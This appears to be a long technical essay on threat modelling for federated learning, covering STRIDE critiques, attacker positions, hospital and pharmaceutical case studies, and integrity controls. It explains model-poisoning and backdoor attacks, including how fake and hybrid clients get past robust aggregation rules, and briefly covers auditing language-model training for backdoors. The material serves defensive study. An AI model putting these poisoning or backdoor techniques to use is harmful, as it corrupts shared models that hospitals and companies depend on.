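STRIDE analyses usually assume that one organisation controls what is inside a boundary and can validate what crosses it. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* relies on the first assumption when it treats flows within a boundary as secure. Hernan and colleagues instead advise analysts to spend less effort on internal flows but not to ignore them, because the boundary may have been drawn in the wrong place.

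*TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), a threat-modelling method for organisations without a clear perimeter, identifies another common assumption, that a system is behaving correctly if every permission check passes. Beyer separates authorisation (permission for a particular action) from authority (what a person or organisation can bring about through permitted actions). In this sense, each hospital in Federation A has authority over a tenth of every round.

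The hosting company can't validate how a hospital uses this authority, because the hospital's part of the training takes place outside the boundary:

$$\Delta_k = F(w_t, D_k, r_k)$$

Here $F$ is the training program, $D_k$ is hospital $k$'s data and $r_k$ stands for random choices such as the order of the batches. The coordinator knows $F$ and $w_t$, and it receives $\Delta_k$. It can check that the update has the right number of parameters, all finite, and that its norm isn't unusually large, but it can't check whether the values are correct because they depend on $D_k$, which it can't see.

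A proof that a hospital ran $F$ correctly would rule out invented updates, but it wouldn't stop the intruder who relabelled the X-rays, because that intruder also ran $F$ correctly, on false data. To catch this attack, someone would have to compare the labels with the X-rays, and the federation exists so that nobody outside the hospital sees the X-rays.

### Is this only the old problem of untrusted input?

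Security engineers have long told programmers to distrust any input from outside their system. Microsoft now gives the same advice for generative-AI applications that handle sensitive data. On this view, a hospital's model update is one more untrusted input, and federated learning doesn't require rethinking trust boundaries.

Marshall and colleagues headed part of their guidance "Changing the way you view Trust Boundaries" and told readers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and whoever supplies it. Shostack objected that he was unsure why this was a change in how to view boundaries and not just a reminder to include all of them.

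He is right about where the boundaries are, since an analyst who followed the Microsoft article by Hernan and colleagues would already have drawn each hospital as an untrusted external entity. Ordinary systems also receive false data in a valid format. The article's sales example includes a salesperson who submits the same figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii.

The usual remedies are less effective in a federation, however. The sales company can check the figures against its official accounts. Marshall and colleagues describe an attacker who submits legitimate anti-virus software as malware so that a model learns to block it, but an analyst can run the file and see that it is harmless. The hosting company of Federation A, by contrast, has no second set of records and cannot see the X-rays. It can compare one hospital's update with the other nine, but honest hospitals with different patients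 also send different updates.

Recovering from bad data is harder too. Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team could trace bad data to the point where it entered, isolate it and retrain the model. A company with a central dataset can delete the bad examples and keep the rest. The hosting company can't tell which X-rays were false, so it would have to discard all of the hospital's updates from the first suspect round onwards, restore the model from before that round and ask the other nine hospitals to train again.

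The remaining option is to limit how much damage an input can do. The Shostack + Friends Blog calls this attenuation and gives the example of passing messages instead of scripts between systems, because scripts would have too much power. Norm clipping similarly reduces the influence of a harmful update, but it doesn't identify the update as harmful.

The objection is therefore only partly right. An assessor can draw the boundary on the diagram in the usual way, but shouldn't give input validation the usual credit as a control.

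### What the Singapore government's guide requires

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has published a guide to deploying federated learning. The guide's *Privacy and Security Controls* section tells teams to define the trust boundaries between the participants' environments, the coordinator, shared infrastructure, repositories, logs, saved models and any added privacy technology. For each boundary, the team should state what crosses it, who can access it and which control protects it.

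A hospital sends its update across the boundary to the hosting company and receives the model and training program. The aggregation service and its administrators have access to what is exchanged. The main control is mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present a certificate. GovTech wants one certificate per client, a coordinator that rejects unknown or revoked clients, and logs that record each client's identity. It warns against relying only on lists of approved network addresses.

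GovTech's starter threat table pairs seven risks with practical controls. The last column below applies them to Federation A.

| Risk or adversary | GovTech's controls | What could still go wrong in Federation A |
|---|---|---|
| External network attacker | TLS and mutual TLS, restricted network paths, limited exposure of clients | The attacker gets into a hospital's training machine by another route |
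| Unauthorised participant | A certificate for each client, revocation, identities in audit logs | A stolen certificate works until someone revokes it |
| Honest-but-curious coordinator | Secure aggregation where single updates should stay hidden | The averaged model still leaks information |
| Inference from updates or the final model | Differentially private training where needed, leakage tests, a record of residual risk | An update reveals a fact about a hospital's patients as a group |
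| Malicious or low-quality update | Monitoring of update statistics, possibly robust aggregation, rules for participation | A harmful update looks ordinary |
| Supply-chain compromise | Signed containers, fixed software versions, lists of components, image scans | A supplier signs software that already contains hidden code |
| Operational misuse | Minimal and temporary access rights, change control, unalterable logs | An administrator misuses access that the job requires |

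Robust aggregation combines updates in a way that limits the influence of unusual ones. By including it, GovTech, unlike a plain STRIDE checklist, accounts for authenticated clients that send harmful updates. But this threat has no obvious place in the three statements for each boundary, so a team could describe what crosses, who has access and which certificate protects the connection, and still overlook the intruder at the tenth hospital. Beyer would also have the team ask, at every crossing, what happens if the source is already compromised.

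Two of GovTech's controls also conflict. Basic secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the coordinator can't compute statistics for each one. GovTech notes that secure aggregation doesn't stop poisoned updates. It can also remove the evidence needed to find them. The team has to decide which threat matters more or use more complex cryptography.

The advice on certificates suits a federation of ten hospitals better than one of a million phones. Cross-device training typically avoids client identifiers, and revoking one phone's certificate achieves little if an attacker can easily get another phone.

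### Criticisms of STRIDE, and the replies

Secure aggregation and monitoring each work well alone, so the conflict between them is hard to find by examining one element at a time. Hernan and colleagues concede they cannot show that components which resist spoofing individually will still resist it when combined, and that threats often appear only when systems are joined. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) similarly reports that some student teams proposed fixes for single components but none for threats that arose between them.

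One response is STRIDE-per-interaction, in which the analyst considers each exchange between elements instead of each element. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) compared it with the per-element version, using 45 master's students, most of them working in pairs on a home-monitoring system. Per-interaction teams found an average of 3.57 correct threats an hour, compared with 2.5 for per-element teams, and 43% of the threats they reported were correct, compared with 40%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the per-element version had done slightly better in an earlier experiment with 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma didn't count the threats that teams missed, so their experiment can't show whether the per-interaction version finds more of the threats that arise between components.

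Another criticism is threat explosion, in which the list of threats grows too long to be useful. The table for Federation A has 22 threats because it shows each kind of element once. Listing every hospital and its two data flows separately would raise the total to 97. In Federation B, each phone would add eight threats, two for the phone and three for each of its two flows, so one million phones would add eight million threats.

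Merging the phones into one element solves the counting problem but doesn't show which threats deserve attention. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which the analyst considers risk before listing threats. *STRIDESEA* (Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the comparison's two industrial case studies, eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats by concentrating on the critical parts of the system. It found no more threats overall in the same time, and the analysis was less systematic. For a federation, this could mean examining the update path closely and the other elements briefly, with some risk of missing a threat elsewhere.

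Jawad and colleagues defend STRIDE as systematic and comprehensive. They agree that it is rarely used beyond listing threats, but see this as a reason to combine it with other methods. In their approach, STRIDE's six categories also organise the attack scenarios, the risk analysis and the choice of controls.

Some critics blame the diagram more than the checklist. Sion and colleagues point out that a data-flow diagram doesn't show how sensitive the data is or whether the recipient treats it as data or as code. This matters in a federation, where an arrow labelled "model" may carry a file that runs code when someone opens it. But a more detailed notation would be harder to learn. In *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for Security Analysis* (2020), Faily, Scandariato and colleagues kept the diagram simple and used it with other models of the system to find tainted flows, which carry data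 that an attacker could have influenced.

In Federation A, if the tenth hospital's update is tainted, so are the average and the new model. All ten hospitals train from that model, so every update in the next round is tainted too. Tracing tainted flows shows how far an attacker's influence could spread, but not how strong that influence is.

Beyer's main objection is that STRIDE doesn't account for who the attacker is or whether several parties might act together. A single hospital can subtract its own update from the total to find the sum of the other nine. Hospitals that pool their updates can subtract all of them, which leaves fewer updates hidden in the sum.

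Beyer therefore adds a separate step to examine groups that could collude. He acknowledges that no controlled study has tested his method. The step could also cause a threat explosion of its own, because ten hospitals and a hosting company can form 2,036 groups of two or more. An assessor can shorten the list by looking for the size at which a group gains a new ability. With secure aggregation, eight colluding hospitals learn only the sum of the other two hospitals' updates, but nine learn the last hospital's update exactly.

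## Who could attack, and with what means

The diagrams of Federation A show where an attack could take place, but not who would carry it out. A threat model describes the attacker's position in the system, goal, knowledge and capabilities, and the resources the attack would require.

Small differences between threat models change what an attack result means. *PoiCGAN* (2026) and *PCDM* (2026) both describe an attacker who controls some clients. In *PoiCGAN*, the attacker can read those clients' data, training procedures and model parameters, and also knows the aggregation rule and any defences built into it. In *PCDM*, the attacker can change the clients' data but not the way they train. The attacker in *PoiCGAN* aims to cause targeted errors, while the one in *PCDM* aims to reduce accuracy overall. A defence that stops one of these attackers may fail against the other.

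*PoiCGAN* measures the attacker's strength as $k/N$, the number of compromised clients divided by the total. In Federation A this ratio can only be a multiple of 10%, so no attack there can match an experiment with 5% malicious clients.

Many designers only choose between an honest-but-curious attacker and a malicious one, who also interferes with training. RTAU's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), an interview on a UK government blog, warns that it is often hard to tell which a real system will face, and that a wrong choice can leave the system poorly defended. Two of the interviewees, Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong, add that researchers still lack a formal model that covers the different assumptions about attackers, which makes defences hard to compare.

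### Seven positions

| Position | Means | Example in Federation A |
|---|---|---|
| Curious coordinator | Follows the protocol and studies whatever arrives | An employee of the hosting company searches updates for patient data |
| Malicious coordinator | Can also alter the model, the training program or the average | The company sends one hospital a model designed to leak more |
| Dishonest participant | Controls its own data, training and update | A hospital invents its updates to save the cost of training |
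| Outsider who takes over participants | Has the participant's means until someone notices | The intruder at the tenth hospital |
| Outsider who registers false participants | Sends updates from clients with no real patients or users | A front company joins as an eleventh hospital |
| Network attacker | Reads, alters, delays or blocks traffic, as far as encryption allows | Someone cuts one hospital's connection during a round |
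| Colluding group | Pools its members' data and access | The hosting company and one hospital compare what they see |

A dishonest hospital and an intruder at an honest one can send the same update, but they need separate entries because different measures deter them. A contract with penalties gives the hospital a reason to behave but does not deter the intruder. Better security at the hospital helps keep out intruders, but it does not stop a hospital that is itself dishonest.

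Some outsiders can attack without joining the federation. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) classifies manipulating updates as an insider attack, but lists both insiders and outsiders as possible sources of poisoned data. For example, a contractor that labels X-rays for four of the ten hospitals could corrupt those hospitals' updates without any access to the federation.

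An attacker can also change position. For example, someone on the network who steals a hospital's certificate can then act as a participant. The threat model gives the attacker's starting position, so the assessor still has to trace where the attack could lead.

### Fake, compromised and hybrid clients

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) found that research on poisoning had split into two lines that assume different attackers. In one, the attacker takes over real clients, usually less than 1% of them. In the other, the attacker adds fake clients until they make up more than 10% of the federation.

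A fake client has no real data and knows only the model that the coordinator sends it. Its attack is correspondingly crude. The attacker picks a model $w'$ with random parameters, which does little better than guessing, and every fake client pulls the shared model towards it:

$$\Delta = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

A large $\lambda$ strengthens the pull. A compromised client has real data, so the attacker can work out what honest updates look like. The attacker averages the honest updates available to them, giving $\bar{\Delta}$, and adds a push in a harmful direction $\omega$:

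$$\Delta = \bar{\Delta} + \gamma\,\omega$$

They then look for the largest $\gamma$ that gets past the aggregation rule.

Mozaffari and colleagues proposed a hybrid attack that uses both compromised and fake clients. The attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to many fake clients, which can then attack as compromised clients would.

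To compare costs, they imagined an attacker who buys control of hacked devices, such as traffic cameras, from a criminal network. Let $c$ be the price of one device and $p$ the share of devices that already run the federation's app and hold real data. For $m$ malicious clients, of which the hybrid attacker needs only $m'$ with real data, the costs are:

$$\text{fake: } cm \qquad \text{compromised: } \frac{cm}{p} \qquad \text{hybrid: } c \cdot \max\!\left(\frac{m'}{p},\, m\right)$$

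If $c$ is $1, $p$ is 1% and there are 100 malicious clients, the fake attack costs $100 and the compromised attack costs $10,000. A hybrid attack with three compromised clients costs $300.

The hundredfold gap comes entirely from the assumed value of $p$. If half of the hacked devices ran the app, the attack using them would cost $200. The formula also gives only the average cost, and an attacker who buys 100 devices to find one with the app has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of finding none.

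The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. The coordinator sampled 25 clients in each of 2,000 rounds. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when 10% of clients were malicious, under four aggregation rules meant to resist such attacks. The median takes the middle value of each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the extreme values before averaging, and Multi-Krum averages only updates that lie close to others. Norm clipping, in the last column, scales down updates that exceed a size limit, and the results shown are for the stricter of two limits.

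| Malicious clients | Cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 27 | 40 | 1 | 26 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 43 | 54 | 35 | 29 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 43 | 56 | 48 | 34 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43 | 56 | 49 | 37 |

Without an attack, accuracy was between 76% and 84%, depending on the aggregation rule. With just one compromised client, the fake clients were nearly as harmful as 100 compromised clients under the median and the trimmed mean, even though the compromised client held only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes. Multi-Krum almost completely resisted clients without data, but not those with synthetic data.

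The attack was much weaker without the generator. When five compromised clients instead shared copies of their real images with the fake clients, the loss under Multi-Krum was only 6.5 points. Because the resulting updates were too similar, the attacker had less room to find a harmful update that the rule would accept.

The number of compromised clients is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's strength if the federation also admits fake clients. In that case, checks on who may register limit the damage from break-ins as well as from fake clients. But the experiment covered only untargeted poisoning of image models, with 5% to 30% of clients malicious. An assessor would still need to estimate how likely an attacker is to control that much of a real federation.

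Mozaffari and colleagues point out that the attacker can skip the break-in if public data resemble the clients' data. Later work has reduced what the attacker needs in other ways. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that earlier attacks with fake identities often relied on sharing real clients' data, which takes substantial resources, and uses artificial data instead. In *PCDM*, the malicious clients generate their poisoned data locally, without outside help. *PoiCGAN* uses a few real samples to generate data for a targeted attack, a type that Mozaffari and colleagues did not study.

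Federation A's defence against fake clients is that everyone knows the ten hospitals. This defence would weaken if the consortium later admitted small clinics based only on a web form. A fake clinic could then get plausible data from public collections of chest X-rays.

### Assuming that most parties are honest

TRUMPET, an EU research project on privacy in federated learning, was prompted in part by the threat of a curious coordinator, attackers on the network and insiders who disrupt training, according to its description in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. FLUTE, a related project on prostate cancer, builds on TRUMPET's platform. Some projects assume a maximum number of attackers instead of describing each one.

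HL7 Europe's *Requirements Federated Learning and mUlti-party computation Techniques for prostatE cancer*, a draft for FLUTE, describes two of TRUMPET's threat models. In one, all parties are honest but curious. In the other, at least 80% of the parties are honest, counting the coordinator as well as the data owners. FLUTE replaces the 80% with an adjustable fraction $t$ and assumes the remaining parties may collude. In another version, $t$ is the share of the data that honest parties hold.

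Federation A's eleven parties are the ten hospitals and the hosting company. Since 80% of eleven is 8.8, at least nine must be honest and at most two may be dishonest. These could be any two parties, so an assessor who adopts the assumption has to show that the controls hold against each of the 55 possible pairs, ten of which include the hosting company. This is far fewer than the 2,036 possible groups, but more demanding than checking each party alone. Two dishonest hospitals would control a fifth of every average.

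If a third hospital is dishonest, the assessment's guarantees no longer hold. The assessor therefore needs a reason to believe that the limit on dishonest hospitals will hold, and signed contracts are not enough. All ten hospitals might run training software from the same supplier, and one compromised release could then make all ten malicious at once.

Whether a federation has enough honest participants can depend on whether the assessor counts parties or data. Suppose at least 80% must be honest, and one dishonest hospital holds 30% of the X-rays. Ten of the eleven parties are honest, which meets the requirement, but they hold only 70% of the data, which doesn't. If three hospitals with 2% of the X-rays each were dishonest instead, the federation would meet the requirement by data but not by parties. For poisoning, the better measure is the one that matches the aggregation weights. Federation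 A weights hospitals equally, so the assessor should count hospitals.

In Federation B, the same 80% would allow 200,000 dishonest phones. A round of 1,000 phones chosen at random would contain 200 of them on average. Nearly half of the rounds would contain more, which is too many for a defence that works only up to 20%, even though the assumption held for the federation as a whole. Under this limit, a dishonest coordinator would also count as just one dishonest party among a million.

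FLUTE adds two possible attackers that an assessor could easily miss. A data hub stores the records of several hospitals, so one of them might collude with someone elsewhere in the federation. Some privacy technologies run inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor, so the chip's manufacturer could also be an attacker. HL7 Europe suggests combining chips from several manufacturers so that the protection fails only if every manufacturer is malicious.

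### MELLODDY: ten rivals and one model

Ten competing pharmaceutical companies had to decide whom to trust in MELLODDY, a three-year European project that trained shared models for drug discovery. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that the companies trained on about 20 million chemical compounds. Most of the data were trade secrets not yet protected by patents.

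The models predicted bioactivity, the effect of a compound on a target such as a protein. Each company's network had two parts. All ten companies trained the first part, the trunk, together. Each kept its own final part, the head, which turned the trunk's output into predictions for that company's own experiments.

For the risk analysis in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) defined the people and data involved, recorded the existing controls, listed the risks from each source, found threats that could cause each risk, and chose further controls. An assessor would repeat these steps until every remaining risk was acceptable, but the published analysis is a single pass that covers only confidentiality.

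Pejo and colleagues considered two risk sources, the participating companies and the server that coordinated training. The assets were the compounds' fingerprints, the targets, the bioactivity values and the model itself. A fingerprint is a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, that encodes a compound's structure. They assumed that a rival who had the fingerprint could identify the compound.

On a severity scale from 1 to 4, they gave a 4 to the risk that someone learns which compound or unpublished target a company used, because this could reveal what drugs it was developing. They gave a 3 to the risk that the server reconstructs the trunk. They then analysed only the risk to compounds and rated how feasible each attack was.

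| Attack | What the attacker needs | Feasibility for a company | Feasibility for the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the trunk's outputs for known and new compounds | The trunk, and labelled data to train a classifier | Difficult | Very difficult |
| Look for a compound's traces in the combined update | The combined update from one round | Easy | Almost negligible |
| Use the timing and size of messages to link a compound to a company | The trunk, and records of network traffic | Very difficult | Very difficult |

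The attack on the combined update requires no training and uses the same property of the first layer that lets an attacker recover an image by division. If an input is zero for every compound in the batch, all the gradients attached to that input are zero. To test for a compound, the attacker takes the positions where its fingerprint is non-zero, on average fewer than 70 out of 32,000, and checks whether more than half of the gradients at each position are non-zero. If they are, the compound was probably in the batch.

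In a simulation with ten participants and public data, this test was right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for the attack on the trunk's outputs. It detected the compound every time it was present, but raised a false alarm for about 35% of the batches without it. The compound was present in half of these trials. If a rival instead tested a long list of compounds and only 1% of them were in the batch, about 3% of the alarms would be right. Repeating the test over many rounds would remove some of the false alarms.

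To get an overall likelihood, Pejo and colleagues treated the two accuracies as independent chances of success, rounded to 0.82 and 0.6:

$$1 - (1 - 0.82)(1 - 0.6) \approx 0.93$$

This overstates the risk, because an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. By the same formula, two attacks that guessed at random would have a combined likelihood of 75%. The two actual attacks are also unlikely to be independent, since both exploit the same trunk.

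Oldenhof and colleagues, citing Pejo and colleagues, report that membership inference is more than 90% accurate on a single participant's update. However, Pejo and colleagues tested combined updates and gave 0.93 only as the overall likelihood. The figure for a single update therefore calls for caution, although membership should be easier to infer from one company's update than from a sum of ten. The figure mattered to MELLODDY because it implied that nobody should see an individual update.

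Average risk can also understate the risk to some compounds. In a university press release about research on medical models (Hellmich, 2026), the researchers criticized earlier assessments of membership inference for measuring only average risk. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025) found that molecules from rare classes were especially exposed, and that these are often the most valuable.

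### Why MELLODDY chose secure aggregation

Differential privacy would have given a guarantee against all these attacks, but the noise it required made the model useless. Pejo and colleagues tested it under easy conditions, with all the data in one place and protection only for single records. A little noise left the model usable, but $\varepsilon$ was 184,365, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. Ten times as much noise lowered $\varepsilon$ to 7.3 but made the model unusable. Even at 7.3, the guarantee does not limit the share of members an attacker could identify if the attacker accepts wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Protecting a company's whole contribution would have required still more noise.

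MELLODDY used secure aggregation instead. In its version, the server couldn't read even the sum of the updates, because the companies added a further mask that only they could remove. The companies still saw the sum, so a rival could find out that somebody had used a compound. *Privacy @ MELLODDY* (Pejó, Remeli and Ács) describes the main privacy objective as making it difficult to link a compound to any one partner.

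This objective is narrower than keeping compounds secret. If a company finds that the shared training data contains a compound it did not supply, it learns that one of nine competitors is interested in that compound.

Secure aggregation also hides a compound's source only while the same companies take part in every round. Pejo and colleagues simulated one company's departure and tested for one of its compounds during 30 passes through the data before the company left and 30 after. The test detected the compound in 26 of the first 30 passes and in none of the last 30. If the departure had made no difference, the probability of such a result would have been about $4 \times 10^{-13}$, so a rival could be confident that the compound belonged to the company that left.

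Oldenhof and colleagues recommend a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. If two companies left together, a rival could still narrow the data's owner down to those two.

An attacker could also force a company to drop out. Pejo and colleagues mention crashes and denial-of-service attacks as possible causes of dropout, so someone who can cut a company's connection might be able to identify its compounds. MELLODDY required all the companies to stay connected and left out the part of the protocol that lets training continue when a participant is missing. This protects confidentiality but reduces availability, since one company's outage can delay the other nine.

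Oldenhof and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation and legal controls made the remaining risks acceptable. This conclusion applies to companies that follow the protocol.

### The case for leaving out active attackers

Neither analysis assessed poisoning. Oldenhof and colleagues justified this with an argument that has three premises:

1. Auditors have checked the code that the clients and the server run.
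2. Corrupting the training data lowers the model's accuracy more for the poisoner than for the other participants.
3. The attacker needs a good model too.

They concluded that participants have no real incentive to attack actively, and considered only honest-but-curious ones.

The audit was thorough. An outside firm examined the platform, each company's security experts reviewed the findings and the code, and at least three companies had to review any later change. The claim that poisoning hurts the poisoner most has weaker support. It rests on 2019 work by Pejó, Tang and Biczók on the losses caused by protecting privacy in collaborative learning. Unlike someone who alters their data only to protect it, a poisoner can choose the changes that harm others most.

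Together, the premises support a reasonable argument about a company that wants the model and could attack it only by making it worse for everyone. The argument is weaker for three other attackers.

An intruder who has taken over one company's systems may not want the model and may welcome any extra harm to that company. The audit makes it harder for the intruder to replace the training program. But each company prepared its data on its own premises, and the audited program will train on whatever data it receives. Pejo and colleagues explicitly exclude hackers from their scope, so the argument about incentives is not meant to cover this case.

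A saboteur inside a participating company may also have little need for the shared model. MELLODDY's models were typically 4% better than a company's own at sorting compounds into active and inactive. A company with strong models might give up that gain to slow nine competitors. It could keep some of the benefit, because the platform let each company choose for each task between the shared models and those it had trained alone. Competitors that noticed the damage could protect themselves by using their own models.

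A company that wants a good model may still attack it by planting a backdoor. *ATR-Bench* (2025) describes a backdoor attack as one that makes the model give the wrong answer on inputs containing a chosen pattern and perform normally on the rest. The poisoner loses little accuracy and knows which inputs to avoid, so the claim that poisoning hurts the poisoner most does not hold for backdoors. Secure aggregation would also stop the other companies from inspecting the poisoner's update.

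MELLODDY's private heads might have made a backdoor harder to plant, because the attacker could influence the shared trunk but not the heads that produced each rival's predictions. Neither paper tested this. Federation A would not have that protection, because all ten hospitals use the whole shared model.

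## What it means for an update to have integrity

The intruder at the tenth hospital sends updates with a genuine certificate, over an encrypted connection and in the agreed format. Whether those updates have integrity depends on what the word means. For a model update it can mean four different things:

1. Origin: the update comes from an enrolled client.
2. Delivery: nobody altered it on the way.
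3. Computation: the client produced it by running the agreed procedure on real data.
4. Effect: it does the model no harm.

An update's integrity depends on its origin, its delivery and the training behind it, and each can hold while the next fails. Suppose a hospital's encrypted connection ends at a proxy server in front of the coordinator. The update comes from the hospital, but a compromised proxy can change the numbers before passing them on. Suppose another hospital has no computer time to spare, so it adds a little noise to last month's update and sends that. The update comes from that hospital and arrives unchanged, but the hospital did no new training to produce it.

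A third hospital trains exactly as agreed on real, correctly labelled X-rays. It uses a portable X-ray machine only for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the model learns to treat that machine's images as urgent. The model then makes the queue worse at hospitals that use portable machines for everyone. The update has the first three properties but still does harm, even without an attack.

A computation depends on both a procedure and the data it runs on. The intruder who relabels X-rays falsifies only the data, while most of the technical controls below deal only with the procedure.

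### Certificates, signatures and replayed updates

A certificate ties a hospital to a public key. The hospital signs its update with the matching private key, and anyone with the certificate can check that the hospital's key made the signature and that the update hasn't changed since. Mutual TLS also checks identities and detects changes, but only up to the point where the connection ends. A signature on the update itself would reveal tampering by a dishonest proxy at that point, and an investigator could still check it years later.

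A signature doesn't show when the hospital sent the update. Someone who has a copy of hospital $k$'s update from round 40 could submit it again in round 41, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent such a replay, the hospital can sign the round number and the starting model along with the update:

$$\sigma_k = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(k,\; t,\; H(w_t),\; H(\Delta_k)\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value that changes if the file does. The coordinator accepts one signed update per hospital per round and rejects any labeled with the wrong round or model.

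These controls work only if the private key stays with the hospital and nobody issues a certificate to an impostor. They require little computation, and a signature in Ed25519, a common scheme, takes 64 bytes. Administering the certificates takes more effort. GovTech advises teams to decide before production who owns each certificate, when it expires, and how to renew it or remove a departing participant.

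The intruder passes all of these checks, because the hospital's training machine signs whatever update it has computed.

### Hardware attestation

Even a machine's operating system can't read or alter what runs inside an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. As *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains, the TEE produces a report with a hash of the running code, signed with a key that the hardware manufacturer has endorsed. The recipient checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected program's hash. If the report also includes a hash of the program's output, the recipient can link a particular result to that program.

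*Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a federated-learning system for agriculture that uses attestation to protect users' data in the cloud. The attestation report covers the virtual machine, its kernel, its boot configuration and the program. Because the program is open source, outsiders can check the reported hash against the published code. To check the hospitals' computation, Federation A would need attestation in the other direction, from each hospital's training machine to the coordinator.

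Such a report would show that a hospital had started the agreed training program on genuine hardware, but not that the X-rays or their labels were real. It describes the software at launch, so it may not reveal that an attacker later exploited a flaw in it. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

The computational overhead depends mainly on the hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training large models entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is impractical because most widely available TEEs protect only the main processor. Its design keeps the model and the random choices inside the TEE, sends the gradient calculations to an unprotected graphics processor (GPU), and recomputes a random sample of the results to check them.

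Suppose a hospital takes 300 steps per round and the TEE rechecks each step with a probability of 5%. If the GPU falsified 60 steps, the TEE would detect at least one about 95% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{60}$). If it falsified only one step, the chance of detection would be 5% in that round but more than 99% over 100 such rounds.

Newer GPUs can be part of the protected environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the processor and the GPU each supply a signed report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both pass. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.18 seconds for its complete attestation, roughly 1% longer than with the built-in tools alone, so a hospital that attested in every round would spend about 20 minutes on it over 1,000 rounds. The greater expense for Federation A would be ten sets of suitable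 hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A hospital would first publish a commitment to its X-rays, which hides them and prevents the hospital from swapping them later. It would then prove that running the agreed program on the committed X-rays produces the update it sent. Everyone would have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip manufacturer.

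Verifying training takes a very large amount of computation for anything beyond small models. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), training a simple model to recognise the digit 0 took less than 20 seconds, while verifying the training took hours.

Some federated systems save time by proving an evaluation of the model instead. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) has each client prove that the model's loss on its local data is below a threshold. Producing the proof took the client 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for a small network and handwritten digits. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) proves the model's evaluation on ten private test examples. For one small recurrent network, proof time on a GPU grew by about 4.4 seconds per example, or 44 seconds for ten.

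At that rate, proving a single evaluation of 3,000 examples, the number a client processes per round in 300 steps of ten, would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes. Proving the training would take longer, because the proof must also cover the gradients and the changes to the model. This is a rough extrapolation, since *ZK-HybridFL* measured the trend only up to 40 examples.

Evaluation proofs don't show that a client trained honestly. The intruder could prove that a model has a low loss on the tenth hospital's X-rays even if the labels on those X-rays are false.

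*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to tie proofs of training to records of where the data came from. Its method generates a proof for each training step and combines these into one proof for a whole pass through the data. In Federation A, X-ray machines could sign each image and radiologists could sign each label, and the hospital could prove that it had trained only on signed records. The intruder would then need a radiologist's key to relabel an image. But if a radiologist mislabeled an image by mistake, the label would still have a valid signature.

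### Repeating the training

An auditor who can see the data can simply repeat the computation. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, designed such a check for organisations that train a language model and worry about a dishonest employee. After each training step, the auditor starts from the same model, uses the batch of data that the trainer declared, and compares the results:

$$\big\lVert W^{\text{auditor}} - W^{\text{trainer}} \big\rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

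The results never match exactly, because computers round numbers and may process them in a different order. So the auditor runs the same training several times and sets $\epsilon$ based on how much the results vary.

Seddik and colleagues reduced the work of each check by recomputing only the model's last layer or layers, where backdoors caused noticeable changes. A check was three times faster than a training step and detected attacks that poisoned as little as 10% of a batch. They tested it on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest language models, so the speedup may not hold for those.

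The auditor needs the batch itself, so the company hosting Federation A couldn't do the audit. A hospital could let an auditor work on its premises. Even then, the method detects only differences between the declared data and the data used, so the intruder would pass by declaring the relabelled X-rays.

### Secure aggregation with three clients

Because computation is hard to verify, a coordinator might instead inspect the finished updates for signs of harm, but secure aggregation prevents this.

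Three hospitals want the coordinator to learn the sum of their updates but not any individual update. Each update is a single whole number. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the remainder after division by 100 is kept. For example, 213 becomes 13 and −132 becomes 68.

First, the hospitals exchange public keys through the coordinator. Each pair uses these keys to derive a secret number, called a mask, that the coordinator can't work out. The lower-numbered hospital in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the higher-numbered one subtracts it. Here hospitals 1 and 2 share the mask 31, hospitals 1 and 3 share 58, and hospitals 2 and 3 share 76.

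| Hospital | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +31 +58 | 93 |
| 2 | 7 | −31 +76 | 52 |
| 3 | 2 | −58 −76 | 68 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 213, or 13 modulo 100 |

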